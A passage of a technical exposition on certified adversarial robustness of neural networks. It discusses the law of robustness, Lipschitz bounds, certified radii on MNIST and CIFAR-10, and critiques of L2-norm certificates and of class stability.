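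1. Combine units that switch on and off along the same hyperplane, and rescale the others. The network becomes a linear function plus Σ_j α_j ReLU(⟨u_j, x⟩ − t_j), where each u_j has length 1 and all the hyperplanes differ.
2. Choose a point on hyperplane j that lies on none of the others. On crossing it in the direction u_j, the slope changes by exactly α_j. Both slopes lie between −L and L, so |α_j| ≤ 2L. (On the sphere, the bound has an extra factor that depends on t_j.)
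3. The rewritten networks therefore have coefficients of limited size, however large the original weights were. A finite set approximates them, and the logarithm of its size is about md, up to a logarithmic factor.
4. Apply the counting argument to this finite set.

The function |x₁| meets the limit in the second step exactly. It equals 2 ReLU(x₁) − x₁, so its coefficient is 2, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

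The second step of the proof works only if the activation function has a kink. If the activation σ is smooth, two units can form the function (σ(⟨u, x⟩ + η) − σ(⟨u, x⟩))/η, whose slope stays bounded as η shrinks even though the output weights ±1/η grow without limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover the softplus networks of 2017, but the version for weights of limited size does.

For 60,000 training points and 1,024 units, √(n/m) is about 7.7. This is only the scale of the lower bound, since it leaves out the constant and the logarithm. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) gives an explicit constant of about 0.007 for networks with bounded weights. If the output weight vector and each unit's input weight vector have norm at most 1, the paper's lower bound is less than 0.06.

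Even taken at face value, a Lipschitz constant of 7.7 would not make certificates meaningless. For inputs of norm 1, a score of 1 would give a radius of 0.13. MNIST images have a norm of about 9, so the radius scales up to about 1.2, which is eleven times the yardstick. The law therefore doesn't explain certified radii below 0.1.

The lower bound may not apply to MNIST, because it assumes random labels, or at least labels with some noise that the network fits. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so a network need not memorise each one. If two classes form well-separated clouds, a single hidden unit can tell them apart, however many points they contain. Bubeck and Sellke explain that without noise, a small model could contain a smooth classifier with perfect accuracy, so the bound would not hold.

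They offer a reading for MNIST that they call "highly speculative". If the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, the law requires about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments they discuss, networks became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. Those experiments limited the change to each pixel instead of the L2 norm of the whole change, and they measured robustness on test images, not Lipschitz constants.

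*Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions to more general data and to classification losses. One allows any distribution of inputs in a bounded region and gives a lower bound of order n^(1/d). With 60,000 images and 784 dimensions, that is 1.01, so the bound is practically meaningless without stronger assumptions about the data.

When labels are noisy, it is a warning sign if the network fits even the examples known to be mislabelled and has very small certified radii around them. Cleaning the labels or stopping training before the network fits the noise can help. Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid their law of robustness. More hidden units make a smaller Lipschitz constant possible.

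With enough units, the constant really can stay bounded. Shmalo gives a network of 2n ReLU units that fits any n labels between −1 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant below 5, provided the inner product of any two training points is between −1/8 and 1/8. For each training point x_i with label y_i, it adds

4y_i [ReLU(⟨x_i, x⟩ − 3/4) − ReLU(⟨x_i, x⟩ − 1)].

This function equals y_i at x_i and falls to zero at the edge of a small cap around it. The caps don't overlap, so the slopes don't add up. On the unit sphere, the second ReLU is always zero, so n units are enough. Bubeck and colleagues had already described such a network with narrower caps and a Lipschitz constant of 10. Random points satisfy the condition on inner products in high enough dimensions, but many pairs of MNIST images don't, because pixel values are never negative and different digits share bright pixels.

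Extra units alone don't make a trained network smooth. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, penalising the path norm to keep the slope low.

| Hidden units | √(n/m) | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 |
| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 |

With sixteen times as many units, the slope fell by only 14%, while √(n/m) fell by 75%. The optimisation may have missed smoother solutions. It is still not known whether networks with far fewer than n units can reach the conjectured rate.

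### A large radius on a useless classifier

A classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite certified radius, so its accuracy is a baseline for certified accuracy at every ε. About 11.4% of the MNIST test images are 1s, so always answering 1 gives a certified accuracy of 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, the baseline is 10%. Chiron and colleagues' network with a Lipschitz limit of 128 had a certified accuracy of only 0.8% at ε = 0.14, lower than a constant classifier's.

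Grosse and colleagues describe a classifier that assigns a label only within a distance ρ of a training point and rejects every other input. If those labels are correct, no adversarial example can fool it. However, they prove that a Gaussian process classifier that behaves this way has learned nothing beyond its stored examples. To learn, it must also classify inputs farther than ρ from the training points.

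The network of caps has the same weakness. It certifies a radius of at least 0.2 at every training point with a label of 1 or −1, but its score is zero outside the caps, where almost every new random input falls. Researchers should therefore compute certificates on test images and count rejected inputs as errors.

If training produces a nearly constant classifier, the remedy is a smaller required radius or a weaker penalty.

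### Changes that the L2 norm measures badly

An L2 ball can exclude harmless changes and include changes that alter the digit. For example, an image of a 1 might be a white vertical bar, 2 pixels wide and 20 high, on a black background.

| Change | L2 norm | Does the digit change? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by one grey level | 0.11 | No |
| The bar 20% darker | 1.3 | No |
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 2.8 | No |
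| Eight black pixels at the top turned white | 2.8 | Possibly, to a 7 |
| The bar moved sideways by one pixel | 6.3 | No |

A radius of 3 would cover the extra stroke, so a classifier certified at that radius would have to label the altered image a 1 even if people read it as a 7. The same radius would not cover a sideways shift of one pixel. A larger radius could cover the shift, but it would still cover the stroke.

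A reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper asked in 2017 whether images that are close in such a norm also look alike. The table shows that they can look different, and that images that look alike can be far apart in the norm. The first problem mostly disappears at very small radii, since few changes of norm 0.1 make a meaningful visible difference. But a certificate of that size also covers few of the changes that occur when people write or scan a digit.

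The norm should suit the expected changes. If each pixel can vary by a fixed amount, as with some kinds of sensor error, one can use the version of the theorem with the matching dual norm. Shifts don't require a Lipschitz constant. Moving an image by up to two pixels in each direction gives only 25 versions, including the original, so one can check them all. Computing a certified radius around each shifted image then covers a shift combined with a small L2 perturbation.

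### Discontinuous classifiers

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, raise a more basic objection. A classifier's final answer is a label, and it jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Using the Lipschitz constant of the scores doesn't solve the problem by itself, they argue, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without moving the boundary. They propose to measure the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead, which they call class stability.

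The objection holds for the Lipschitz constant alone, but a certificate divides the margin by that constant, so rescaling doesn't change the certificate. Von Berg and colleagues use the same quotient in the second half of their paper and show that its average is at most the class stability.

Their measure also leads to a law of robustness for labels instead of scores. Under assumptions about the data and label noise similar to Bubeck and Sellke's, a classifier that fits the noise has a class stability of at most the order of √(p/(nd)). Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family, and the bound holds when d is large and p is at least n. When p ≈ n, the bound is about 1/√d, and keeping it from shrinking as d grows requires p ≈ nd.

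In experiments on CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks of eight hidden layers, class stability and the ratio of margin to a Lipschitz bound both increased with width. von Berg and colleagues estimated class stability with attacks, so those values may be too high, while the ratio based on a valid bound errs on the low side. Both measures are averages, and a constant classifier would score higher than every network on either one.

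The objection does hold when the scores jump. von Berg and colleagues also trained networks whose hidden units output one of two fixed values, depending on the sign of their input. An arbitrarily small change to the network's input can alter a score by a fixed amount, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists and the quotient gives no certificate. Rounding the pixels before they reach an ordinary network causes the same problem. Such classifiers can still have decision boundaries far from most inputs, but proving this requires another method. For a small network with two-valued units, the mixed-integer approach described earlier would work, with one 0-or-1 variable for each unit that might switch.
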